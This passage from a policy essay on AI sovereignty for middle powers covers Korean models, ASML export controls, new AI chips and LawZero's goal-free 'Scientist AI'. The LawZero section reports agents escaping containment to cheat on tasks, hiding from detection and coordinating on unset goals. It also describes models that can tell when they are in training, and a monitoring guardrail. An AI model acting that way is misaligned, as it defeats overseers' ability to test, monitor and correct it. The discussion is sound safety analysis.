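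The essay compares this with South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised against a Korean steel mill because the country had no ore, little capital and an efficient competitor in nearby Japan. Korea built one anyway, and by 1985 its steelmaker, POSCO, made steel more cheaply than Nippon Steel. The comparison is less encouraging than it looks because Japanese steelmakers sold POSCO the plant and trained its workers, and Japanese reparations paid for part of it. American AI companies, by contrast, restrict access to stop followers from learning from their models.

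The Korean company Naver makes the same argument. It has put 4,000 of its own chips, worth about 200 billion won, into a model for cyber defence. According to 장 (2026), in *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것*, Naver's reason is that Korea needs a model it can use in a national emergency without relying on foreign ones.

A national model's value as a fallback depends on how much better it would be than the next best fallback, a downloaded model. Suppose Korea's $3.5 billion buys a model that stays useful for two years, and the chance of a serious cut-off in any year is one in ten. To justify its cost, the national model would have to save about $17 billion more in a cut-off year than the downloaded one would, which is close to 1% of Korea's national income. That is a lot to expect from an office assistant, but it is more believable for defence, policing and power grids, where a government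 may refuse to run a Chinese model at all. The calculation leaves out the value of the chips and trained engineers that Korea would keep.

The essay proposes the fallback for fields where small differences in ability matter, such as national security, but a model some months behind helps least in those fields.

### The argument against a fast follower

A fast follower is a developer that stays a steady distance behind the frontier by reproducing the leaders' results. Leicht thinks this strategy solves the wrong problem. If Washington restricts access to the best models and those models decide economic and military contests, having weaker models won't help. If access stays open, a country is better off importing the models and spending its money on using them well.

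Real cut-offs fall between Leicht's two cases. The one in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks and hit some users harder than others, and a decent substitute would have covered most of what they lost. A government also has to decide before it knows which case it will face, because a laboratory takes years to build. If no cut-off came, as in Leicht's second case, that wouldn't show that preparing for one had been unnecessary.

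The first case is stronger because followers reproduce what they can see. If the best models serve only the American government and a few approved companies, a follower can't train on their answers or even measure how far behind it is. Leicht grants that followers still weaken American leverage a little and let a company adapt a model to private data without showing that data to a foreign supplier. Leicht would encourage them through ordinary economic policy, but not through a large national project like the one Korea is now planning.

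Some companies behind the leaders are trying to gain scale by merging. The Toronto company Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, of Heidelberg, in 2026. Aleph Alpha had already stopped competing on large general models in 2024, so the deal probably helped Cohere more by adding German customers than by adding computing power.

### What a real attempt would cost

For a country that believes the first case, Leicht sees the $500 billion coalition project as the only serious response and dismisses anything less as "sovereignty theatre". The most likely members would be the EU, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. Leicht claims only that the $500 billion estimate is the right order of magnitude. It breaks down as follows.

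| Item, over four years | $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and host regions on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying about half of the members' existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity, power stations and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
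| Total | 486–511 |

Computing and power make up about two-thirds of the total. The staff bill includes $2.5 billion for about seven founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, $40 billion for about 3,000 others, and $10 billion to replace the shares that recruits would give up by leaving American companies. The figure for senior researchers looks too high. At Leicht's own rate of $5–8 million a year, 150 people would cost $3–5 billion over four years, though correcting this would hardly change the total.

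The chips matter far more, and Korea's budget provides a rough check on Leicht's estimate of their cost. Leicht allows a little under $100,000 per chip, including the building. Korea plans to pay about $290,000 for each Vera Rubin chip, but by Nvidia's figures that chip trains models about 3.5 times as fast as the Blackwell chips Leicht counts, so the two prices for the same amount of training are close.

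It is less clear that the project needs 3 million chips. If each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about nine hours, and according to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that. Almost all of the capacity would therefore go to experiments and coding agents. Leicht gets the 3 million figure by assuming the project must match one large American laboratory's planned build-out. That is a reasonable way to make sure the project has enough chips, but nobody knows whether half as many would do.

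On the same basis, Korea's 10,000 chips equal about 35,000 of Leicht's, or a little over 1% of the fleet, and the full 16 trillion won is about 2.4% of the money. DeepSeek got within months of the frontier with servers worth perhaps $1.6 billion. Closing the last few months of the gap seems to cost far more than all the progress before it, and a government's choice between Korea's plan and Leicht's depends on how much it values those months.

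Leicht doesn't expect any government to pay. For now, Leicht recommends access deals and American investment, and reserves the big project in case Washington keeps cutting off its allies. The project would also have to keep buying American chips while competing with American companies, and Leicht would protect it by threatening to retaliate against the chip industry.

### Whether followers lack the leaders' coding agents

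Leicht's most original objection is that followers will fall further behind as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. Agents already write and run much of the code in the leading laboratories. If a company keeps its best agents for itself, only its own research speeds up. Anthropic has limited the use of its most advanced models for developing rival frontier models.

How much a follower is slowed by having weaker agents depends on how much of the work agents can do. Suppose coding takes half of a research project and waiting for experiments takes the other half. If the leader's agents make coding ten times faster, the whole project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time. A follower whose agents make coding only five times faster needs 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so it is only about 9% slower. If agents can do nine-tenths of the project, the leader needs 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the former time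 and the follower 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28, so the follower is 47% slower. If that gap were repeated over several generations of models, it would soon be too large to close.

The evidence so far fits the first calculation better. Chinese developers stayed within months of the best public models through 2026, when American laboratories were already using agents heavily. Followers can also rent the leaders' public agents or run open-weight ones, so they lack only the unreleased versions. But agents can do a growing share of the work, so this evidence will soon be out of date.

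Agents also need chips to run on. The pooled project would have to divide Korea's 10,000 chips among training runs, experiments and agents, and decide which to delay.

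## Lithography machines and new kinds of chip

A middle power can also gain security by controlling a part of the AI supply chain that others need. The Dutch company ASML has the strongest such position because no one else makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Some policy writers want middle powers to trade such positions for access to American AI. Companies in Germany, South Korea and Japan are designing AI chips that could reduce the need for Nvidia's.

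### What ASML's machines do

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers. A lithography machine prints each layer's pattern by projecting light onto a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating. The size of the smallest detail it can print is roughly proportional to the wavelength of the light divided by the machine's numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light its optics gather.

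The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres with an aperture of 1.35, so their ratio of wavelength to aperture is 143 nanometres. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, mostly with an aperture of 0.33, which gives a ratio of 41 nanometres. An EUV machine can therefore print details about 3.5 times finer in one exposure. Chipmakers can partly close this gap with DUV by printing a layer in several passes, but each pass adds cost and errors. This is why Washington restricted EUV machines first and DUV machines later.

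Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. They make the light by firing a laser at droplets of tin. The most advanced ones cost about $380 million each, according to the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty*.

### How a Dutch company got the monopoly

Japanese and American researchers showed in the 1980s that extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography might work. In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers formed a consortium that paid three US national laboratories about $250 million to develop it. Nikon and Canon of Japan led the market for lithography machines at the time, but Washington had quarrelled with Japan over chips for years, and neither company joined the consortium. ASML, which was smaller and seemed less threatening, joined in 1999 after promising to do research and buy parts in the United States.

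Developing EUV for large-scale use took another twenty years. ASML delivered its first prototypes to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers began large-scale production with EUV only around 2019. By its own count, ASML spent more than €6 billion on the research. Its customers shared the risk. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought 23% of the company for €3.85 billion and promised about €1.4 billion more for research.

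ASML left some of the hardest parts to two German companies. Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Trumpf makes the laser that hits the tin. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, a San Diego company that was struggling to make the light source bright enough. In 2016 it paid €1 billion for just under a quarter of Zeiss's chip-optics business and promised about €760 million more to fund research and equipment for the next generation of machines. All these companies had worked together for more than a decade before EUV earned much money.

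Nikon built an EUV test machine in the late 2000s but never sold one to a factory. Its exclusion from the American consortium probably hurt it less than losing customers did, since Japan had its own state-backed EUV programme. In the mid-2000s ASML pulled ahead in immersion machines, the best kind of DUV machine, which print through a thin film of water. Nikon lost much of its market just when it needed money for EUV, and Canon never sold an immersion machine. Nikon and Canon also made more of each machine themselves than ASML did, so they had fewer partners to share the cost.

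ASML turned research done elsewhere into a product, as Korean manufacturers did with Qualcomm's phone technology. In both cases, foreign parties kept some of their claim on the technology.

### Who decided what ASML could sell to China

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker. The US could claim legal control over a foreign product if American parts made up more than a quarter of its value, but officials found that the machine fell below that threshold, so they had to persuade the Dutch instead. The Dutch government let the licence lapse in 2019, around the time Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

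| Date | Restriction | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No EUV machines for China | The Hague, after American pressure |
| October 2022 | Broad limits on chipmaking equipment for China, including work there by Americans | Washington alone |
| September 2023 | Dutch licences needed for newer immersion DUV machines | The Hague, after talks with Washington and Tokyo |
| Late 2023 | American control of two older DUV models for some Chinese factories | Washington alone |
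| September 2024 | Dutch licences needed for those same two models | The Hague, replacing the American rule |
| April 2025 | Dutch licences needed for more measuring and inspection equipment | The Hague |

The Dutch government wrote most of these rules, but the US government started nearly every round of restrictions. In the US House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar credits the first Trump administration with successfully pressing the Dutch to stop EUV exports. The burden was also uneven, since American companies could still sell China their most advanced etching equipment in 2019, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*.

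The Dutch acted partly under US pressure and partly because their ministers had their own security worries about China. The 2024 rule also gave them back some control, because ASML then applied to The Hague for its licences instead of Washington. That December, the US exempted the Netherlands and Japan from a new rule on foreign-made equipment because both had comparable controls. The Dutch could therefore make their own licensing decisions, provided these largely matched what Washington wanted.

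### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, before Congress since April 2026, would remove most of that discretion. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls itself (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Those controls would cover any machine with even one American component (Casteels 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). That includes nearly everything ASML builds, including every EUV machine, because the EUV light source still comes from San Diego. The Dutch had some freedom in 2019 only because American law set the threshold for American content at a quarter, which Congress can change.

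ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year. JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act, a US bill to expand the ban on chip equipment, would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. As of 5 December, the bill's sponsors were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill and pass it before the holiday recess.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). So far the government has mostly lobbied. If the US bill to curb ASML's sales passes, the government intends to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce the law, according to Reuters reporting cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

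Each new restriction gives customers a reason to look for another supplier, so a country that uses a monopoly as a threat loses it sooner. Reuters (2026) reported that a Chinese state-owned company was leading an effort to mass-produce immersion DUV machines, and ASML's shares fell about 10% in two days. Substrate, an American start-up, raised $100 million in 2025 to develop a rival to EUV. Neither company is likely to replace ASML soon.

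### Trading supply for access to AI

The Dutch never used a veto against Washington's wishes, and ASML's position drew American pressure that a less important company would have escaped. The export record therefore does not support the World Economic Forum article's claim that ASML gives the Netherlands "effective veto power" over one irreplaceable part of the AI supply chain.

*The Future's Not Set*, guywj's June 2026 reply to Leicht's $500 billion plan, accepts that ASML has produced almost no real leverage. It argues that this is because the United States can always retaliate in another field, such as defence, finance or trade. But nobody has yet tried pooling several countries' strengths. The essay borrows an outline from Judith Dada, who wrote in the Economist that middle powers could combine Dutch lithography, Korean memory chips, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian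 energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise. The coalition would offer these resources in exchange for access to American frontier models. It would cost little, and if it worked, its members could later use the same alliance to build a frontier model.

The plan depends on the members staying together while the United States offers each of them a better separate deal. This will be hard because the United States prefers to deal with one country at a time and, as Casteels notes, export control is a national power under EU law. The EU's law against economic coercion, in force since 2023, lets it restrict exports collectively after a vote, but it covers only the European members.

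Such a deal would also be hard to enforce. Washington can count the machines that arrive in Arizona, but an ally cannot easily tell whether the best model it is offered is the best that exists. ENISA, for example, got Mythos 5 but not the newer Mythos 5.1. Supply leverage might have shortened the June cut-off, but it probably would not have prevented it, because nobody in Washington seems to have considered how allies would react.

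### Leicht's plan to deter a chip embargo

Leicht wants to use the same assets for a narrower purpose, to deter the United States from cutting off chips. A coalition building its own frontier model would depend on American chips, and Washington could stop their sale at any time. Under Leicht's "coercion shield", the coalition would threaten to respond by withholding EUV machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips.

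Leicht thinks this has a better chance of working than earlier ideas for using ASML, because the coalition would ask only that the US keep selling. The threat would also frighten Nvidia, which depends on those supplies and has influence in the White House. For the plan to work, every member must commit to it beforehand, and American officials must think the project so unlikely to succeed that it isn't worth a fight. If the project began to succeed, those officials would have more reason to stop it.

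Leicht calls this a "highly risky bet" because it uses the coalition's best assets to protect a single project. Leicht also doubts that South Korea or Japan would reliably join, and without them the coalition loses most of the world's advanced memory chips and much of its chipmaking equipment.

The threat would also work slowly. ASML had sold roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025 and was adding about 50 a year. If it stopped deliveries, chipmakers would keep their existing machines and lose only new capacity, about a sixth of the current total each year. That loss would take months to appear, because new machines do not affect output immediately. An American embargo on chips, by contrast, would hurt the project from the first day. Refusing to service the installed machines would act faster than stopping deliveries, but most are in Taiwan and South Korea, and the ones in Taiwan make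 the Nvidia chips that the coalition wants to buy. Washington could respond by withholding the light source, without which ASML cannot finish an EUV machine.

The threat could still be useful. Nvidia would lose a great deal even from uncertainty about future supply, and a threat can deter even if both sides would regret its being carried out. But Leicht told Reed (2026) that the US could also retaliate with tariffs or by withholding intelligence, including over Ukraine, and that no clever AI policy solves this. A European government that relies on American help against Russia would struggle to convince Washington that it would carry out the threat.

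Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) rejects using supply positions as leverage because this invites the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It recommends making mutual dependence more visible and keeping stocks of chips, so that a sudden cut-off does less damage. This advice is sound, but stocks only delay a shortage, and a laboratory that needs new chips every year would use them up quickly.

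### Caffarra's objection

Leicht makes a milder version of the argument in *Forging a Pax Silica*, imagining an alliance where each side provides something the other needs. Leicht's later essay "Alliance Engine" applies this to industry, with American companies supplying models and Europe supplying factories, industrial data and sites for data centres.

The competition economist Cristina Caffarra thinks such an arrangement would leave Europe worse off. In October, Caffarra (2026) called it "more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory" in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*. A month later, in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) argued that the profits from a partnership go to whoever has more bargaining power, which depends on what each side could do without the other. Once a factory runs on one company's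 model and computers, it has no alternative. A contract signed earlier won't help, because circumstances change and long contracts are rarely enforceable. Caffarra wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure.

Korea's reactor licence supports the point about contracts, since Korea still had to pay Westinghouse for exports. But Caffarra may overstate how hard it is for users to leave a model. Businesses can often switch models in days, and factories now have an alternative in the open-weight models that Caffarra praises, which they would not have had a few years ago. The lock-in would come more from the cloud service and the years of company data built around the model, so the terms for those matter most.

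Caffarra's objection is aimed at the factory plan and applies less well to ASML. ASML's customers have no other supplier to turn to, and the company earned €5 billion on sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It has commercial leverage, but the Dutch government cannot use much of it, because the Netherlands needs American components, markets and protection more than the United States needs Dutch consent.

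### Chips that imitate brains or use light

Think tanks that favour specialisation also want Europe to look for the next ASML. The Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* proposes protecting lithography and optics while backing new technologies that could give Europe leverage later. New kinds of AI chip are obvious candidates. But they face a harder version of Hooker's hardware lottery, because a new chip is useful only if it runs today's methods well or someone invents better methods for it.

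SpiNNcloud, a start-up from Dresden's technical university, sells computers based on SpiNNaker2, a chip that the university developed with the University of Manchester. Each chip has 152 small processors that stay mostly idle until a signal reaches them, roughly as nerve cells do. This saves energy when there are few signals. But in a transformer, nearly every number is used in every step, so most of the processors would be busy most of the time and the saving would shrink.

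In 2023 Dresden researchers ran a language model on a single SpiNNaker2 chip, the first to run on a brain-inspired chip. The model performed about as well as an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers displaced after 2017. SpiNNcloud's customers so far are mostly research institutions, including the American weapons laboratory Sandia, which installed a machine with about 175,000 processors in 2025. The company advertises large energy savings over graphics chips, but those are its own figures. The European Innovation Council gave it a grant of €2.5 million, which is very small for a chip company.

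Q.ANT, a Stuttgart company spun out in 2018 from Trumpf, which makes ASML's lasers, builds chips that calculate with light. Light passing through a suitably designed circuit can multiply numbers or calculate a nonlinear function in one step, with little heat. The gain is limited because the numbers must still be read from electronic memory, converted to light and converted back. Q.ANT has advertised energy savings of up to thirty times. To save that much on a whole task, the remaining electronic work could use no more than about 3% of the energy the task took before.

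Q.ANT raised €62 million in July 2025, and the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich installed one of its processors that month to test it on real work. The company listed its first commercial processor at about 100 million operations a second. A leading AI chip performs around 10¹⁵, or ten million times as many. Q.ANT has demonstrated small neural networks, such as ones that recognise images. Neither Q.ANT nor SpiNNcloud had submitted results to MLPerf, the industry's shared speed test, by the end of 2025.

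### Korean and Japanese AI chips

South Korean start-ups took a more conventional route, designing accelerators for inference, which means running a model that is already trained. Their chips can run much larger models. To write one token, a chip has to read all the model's active parameters from memory. A model with 32 billion parameters at one byte each requires reading 32 gigabytes per token, so a card that reads 1,500 gigabytes a second can write at most about 47 tokens a second for a single user. When the card serves many users at once, they share each read. Fast memory therefore matters at least as much as fast arithmetic, and Korean companies make most of the world's fast memory.

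| Chip | Designer | Where it is made | What it has run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker2 | Dresden and Manchester universities | Germany | Brain simulations, one small language model |
| Q.ANT's processor | Q.ANT, Germany | Germany | Small networks |
| RNGD | FuriosaAI, South Korea | Taiwan | LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE |
| Rebel-Quad | Rebellions, South Korea | South Korea | Large open-weight models, in the company's own demonstrations |
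| MN-Core | Preferred Networks, Japan | Taiwan | Simulations, image recognition |

FuriosaAI turned down an $800 million offer from Meta in 2025 and raised about $125 million that summer. LG AI Research, one of the teams in Korea's national model contest, tested FuriosaAI's chip for about seven months and reported 2.25 times as much output per watt as the graphics chips it had been using. LG was a prospective customer, so its result is better evidence than a manufacturer's figure, though LG also had an interest in seeing a Korean chip succeed.

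Rebellions raised $250 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $1.4 billion. Its earlier chip, ATOM, beat small Nvidia and Qualcomm chips in the 2023 MLPerf benchmarks, but those tests used an image model and a language model that each had well under a billion parameters. Its larger chip, Rebel-Quad, matters more for sovereignty because Samsung makes both the chip and its memory. No other middle power is as close as South Korea to producing a modern AI chip at home, although Samsung's factories still use ASML's machines and American design software.

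These start-ups compete with Nvidia, which spent nearly $13 billion on research in its 2025 financial year, about as much each week as Rebellions raised in its whole round. Korea's planned frontier project will still train on 10,000 Nvidia chips. A Korean inference chip would let the country serve more users if Washington blocked sales of new Nvidia chips, but it would make little difference in the first months of an embargo, because the Nvidia chips already in Korea would keep working.

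Japan has come closer to training on its own hardware. In 2024 researchers released Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on Fugaku, a supercomputer whose processors Fujitsu designed and TSMC made. The training data came to nearly 400 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3 × 10²² operations, around a hundredth of what DeepSeek used for V3. The model was good at Japanese for its size, but the project used about 13,800 of Fugaku's processors to train a model far smaller than the leading ones.

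Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company, designed MN-Core to do a lot of arithmetic with little electricity. A supercomputer with these chips topped the Green500, an independent ranking of energy efficiency, in June 2020 and in 2021. The ranking uses a test that solves large systems of equations, so it is weak evidence of how well the chips would run language models. The company trained its own large language model on Nvidia chips.

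By 2025 the Japanese government had also committed about ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus, which plans to mass-produce leading-edge chips at a factory in Hokkaido from 2027. Rapidus prints with ASML's machines and licensed its production technology from IBM, so Japan is starting from an American design, much as it did with its first large rockets. The factory would reduce Japan's dependence on Taiwan more than its dependence on the United States.

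Preferred Networks has joined Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and factories. Noetra has investment from 44 companies and organisations. According to Brookings, it plans to train the models on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

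## LawZero and AI designed for safety

LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, rejected the leaders' method because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, thinks it produces dangerous AI, whereas AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence rejected it because they expect another method to produce more capable AI. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, launched LawZero in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would answer questions about the world but have no goals and take no actions. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments promised LawZero up to C$300 million.

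### Why Bengio wants AI without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the worst risks of advanced AI come from agency, the ability to act on the world in pursuit of goals. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running and gain resources, since both help it succeed. Developers also don't know how to specify a goal so precisely that a very capable system cannot satisfy it harmfully.

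A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), argues that ordinary training can give AI models goals that nobody chose. A language model that learns from human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation along with human knowledge. Rewarding it for answers that people rate highly can then teach it to flatter them.

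By September 2026, Bengio could cite real incidents. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together towards goals nobody had set. These incidents are good evidence that the problem exists, but weaker evidence that removing goals is the best remedy, because better training of ordinary agents might also make such incidents less common.

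### Understanding without preference

A non-technical overview on LawZero's research page describes agency as depending on three properties, each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances (what a system can do in the world) and goal-directedness (how strongly it steers towards particular outcomes). A chess program, for example, plays brilliantly and always tries to win, but it has few affordances because it can only move pieces on a board. Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible, with as few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

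This only works if a system can understand the world deeply without preferring one outcome to another. Weather models show that this is possible on a small scale, since they forecast where hurricanes will land without preferring one place to another. A general system would be harder to keep neutral because its subject includes people, their plans and its own effect on them. Bengio and co-authors argue that predicting how a liar will behave is different from lying, and their design tries to preserve that difference during training.

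### How Scientist AI would work

The system's core is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a context and a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior. Calculating this means giving every possible explanation of the world a starting probability, higher for simpler explanations, and then raising or lowering that probability according to how well the explanation accounts for the data. Nobody can do this exactly for the whole world, so the network learns to approximate it.

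The training data would first go through a step called contextualization, in which software marks each record either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or as something that somebody said. The 2026 paper's example is a claim from the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The data would record, truthfully, that the society made this claim in 2025, and the Predictor would have to work out whether the claim itself is true. A language model, by contrast, learns to produce sentences like the society's claim.

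During training, the system must consider "this claim is true" as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. If dozens of ships' logs from different countries mention a reef in the same place, the simplest explanation is that the reef is there. The Predictor should therefore learn to separate what is true from what people tend to write. Bengio and colleagues assume that this will also work in subjects with few directly recorded facts, such as politics or history, but they say experiments still have to confirm it. Much of the design depends on this assumption, because if it is wrong, the Predictor will only report popular opinion with a probability attached.

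For hard questions, a second network called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor gives each one a probability. These probabilities contribute to the final answer, so a user can read the reasoning and see which step is weakest.

Consequence invariance is the rule meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. Under this rule, training never uses the effects of the Predictor's answers. The network learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not reward it because an answer led to a good result or choose between two versions by checking which did better after release. Training therefore doesn't reward a Predictor for changing the world to match its forecasts.

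Predictions can still change the world, as when a published election forecast affects the vote. The 2025 paper suggests asking the system to predict as if it did not exist or had no influence. The later paper treats publishing a forecast as an event whose effects the Predictor can estimate, and leaves separate code to decide whether to publish.

That code, called the scaffold, would handle anything that requires action. It would also run the guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause a specified harm, compared with doing nothing. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% if the system does nothing and 3% if it acts. The odds of harm rise from 1:99 to 3:97, about a threefold increase, and the natural logarithm of the ratio between them is 1.12. If the operators had set the limit at 0.7, which allows the odds to double, the guardrail would block the action.

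Such a rule treats a rise from one in a million to three in a million the same way. Operators would therefore have to set the limits carefully for each kind of harm, or the guardrail would block many actions that carry almost no risk.

### The proof and its two unknown numbers

The 2026 paper also argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Its main theorem is a simple inequality:

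P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those that fit the data equally well, before training makes any of them more likely. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million.

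Nobody has measured R or C, so the theorem is only as useful as the arguments that both are small. The argument that R is small is that a serious catastrophe would require many wrong safety judgments that all fit together. If a harmful plan needed ten such errors and each had an independent one in ten chance of occurring, all ten would occur once in ten billion cases. But neural networks often make related mistakes, because one misunderstanding affects many answers, and this would make the chance much higher. The argument that C is small is that consequence invariance removes any incentive in training to seek out the dangerous cases. That is plausible, though training can favour things nobody intended.

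The guarantee is also narrow. It covers hidden goals in the Predictor but not harm from unintentional errors or misuse. It measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available data, so a hazard that barely appears in the data could go unnoticed.

### What exists so far

| Part | State of the published work |
|---|---|
| Contextualization | A list of requirements, with no finished algorithm |
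| Predictor | A mathematical definition and a conditional safety proof |
| Explainer | A definition and rules for training it |
| Scaffold and guardrail | A definition, with a threshold for blocking actions |

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. The one experiment on LawZero's research page used other developers' models, from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence in a text, either by switching off some signals or by adding random noise. They then asked the model, in a multiple-choice question, which sentence they had disturbed. All the models identified the sentence easily, often without a mistake. After seeing a few examples, they could also learn to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

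This matters because developers often switch off signals during training but not afterwards, so a model that notices the difference might be able to tell that it is in training. Tests of models assume that they behave the same way during and after training. The result therefore supports Bengio's worries about today's models but does not test his alternative.

Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that he was "very confident" that developers can build AI without hidden goals (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). He admitted that few of the people who worry about catastrophic AI risks share this view.

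### Forty people and C$300 million

LawZero started with about US$30 million from donors, and a Gates Foundation grant took the total past US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In July Nvidia donated computing resources of undisclosed size. On 16 September Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million), about six times the total LawZero had previously reported raising.

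The money will pay for an office in Berlin, more researchers, and dedicated computers in Canada run with the Canadian data centre companies Hypertec and 5C, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July, and its executive director, Sam Ramadori, expected about 100 within a year and well over 300 eventually, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026).

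For a frontier laboratory these are tiny sums. Patriquin gives OpenAI's valuation in March as US$852 billion, though chips are a fairer comparison because a valuation is not a budget. If LawZero spent all the new money on chips at the price Leicht assumes for his $500 billion project, it would get a little over 2,000, less than a thousandth of Leicht's fleet. Those chips would need about a year and a half for a single training run of 10²⁶ operations. But DeepSeek trained V3 on about as many older chips. LawZero could probably afford to test whether its method works, but it would need far more money to take the method to the frontier.

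### Turning a predictor into an agent

Software could use an accurate Predictor to find which of several plans is most likely to succeed, then carry out that plan. The combination would be an agent, even though the Predictor itself has no goals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not rule this out.

They answer that people could then see the goal. Engineers could read the scaffold's code, and the guardrail could check each action. In a language model trained to act, the goals are spread through billions of parameters that nobody can read. A separate paper, *AI Safety* (2026), accepts this division between predictor and scaffold but argues that the whole system would still need independent verification and operational controls.

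This reply addresses goals that emerge by accident better than it addresses misuse by whoever owns the system. An operator with bad intentions could write a scaffold that serves harmful goals, and a more honest Predictor would make that operator more effective. Bengio fears both problems, and told Goldman that even a safe method could become "a tool of domination". LawZero appointed a board partly to decide whom to work with and how to share its research. The board includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment.

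It may also be impossible to keep goals out of a system that reasons well enough. An optimiser might form inside the Predictor without anyone rewarding it, and the Explainer can only expose reasoning that the system can put into words. The 2026 paper acknowledges that this problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge, is only partly solved. The fallback is the argument about rarity, which no measurements support yet.

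### What safety might cost in capability

Companies pay for agents that write software, handle customer service and run errands. Scientist AI would do none of this by itself. Bengio has called the commercial pressure to automate work "irresistible", which helps explain why the large developers have not tried his approach.

LawZero also does not plan to begin with an existing language model, because the Predictor would inherit that model's learned drives. This gives up a valuable head start, since the Predictor has to learn everything from prepared data. Bengio and co-authors suggest fine-tuning an existing model as an experiment, to compare safety and accuracy. That would be much cheaper and would probably produce the first useful evidence, but it would not test the full safety argument.

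The 2025 paper claims, however, that Scientist AI would become both safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more compute brings the network closer to it. If so, its developers would not face the trade-off between safety and capability that developers of agents may face. But this claim is about the ideal case. Nobody knows how much compute a Predictor would need to match a language model on ordinary questions. It could need far more, because it would have to weigh many explanations where a language model simply picks the next word.

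Two of the proposed uses do not require a system that outperforms agents at their tasks. In science, the system could estimate the likelihood of competing theories, and researchers could choose the experiment that would best distinguish between them. As a guardrail, it would only have to judge other systems' actions. But judging a step in a long software project takes much of the skill needed to write it. A guardrail much weaker than the agent it supervises would either miss problems or refuse so often that customers would soon switch it off.

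LawZero plans to start by adding the guardrail to existing models and has mentioned the Toronto company Cohere as a possible partner. It has not decided what its eventual product will be.

### Nvidia's gift and the Canadian computers

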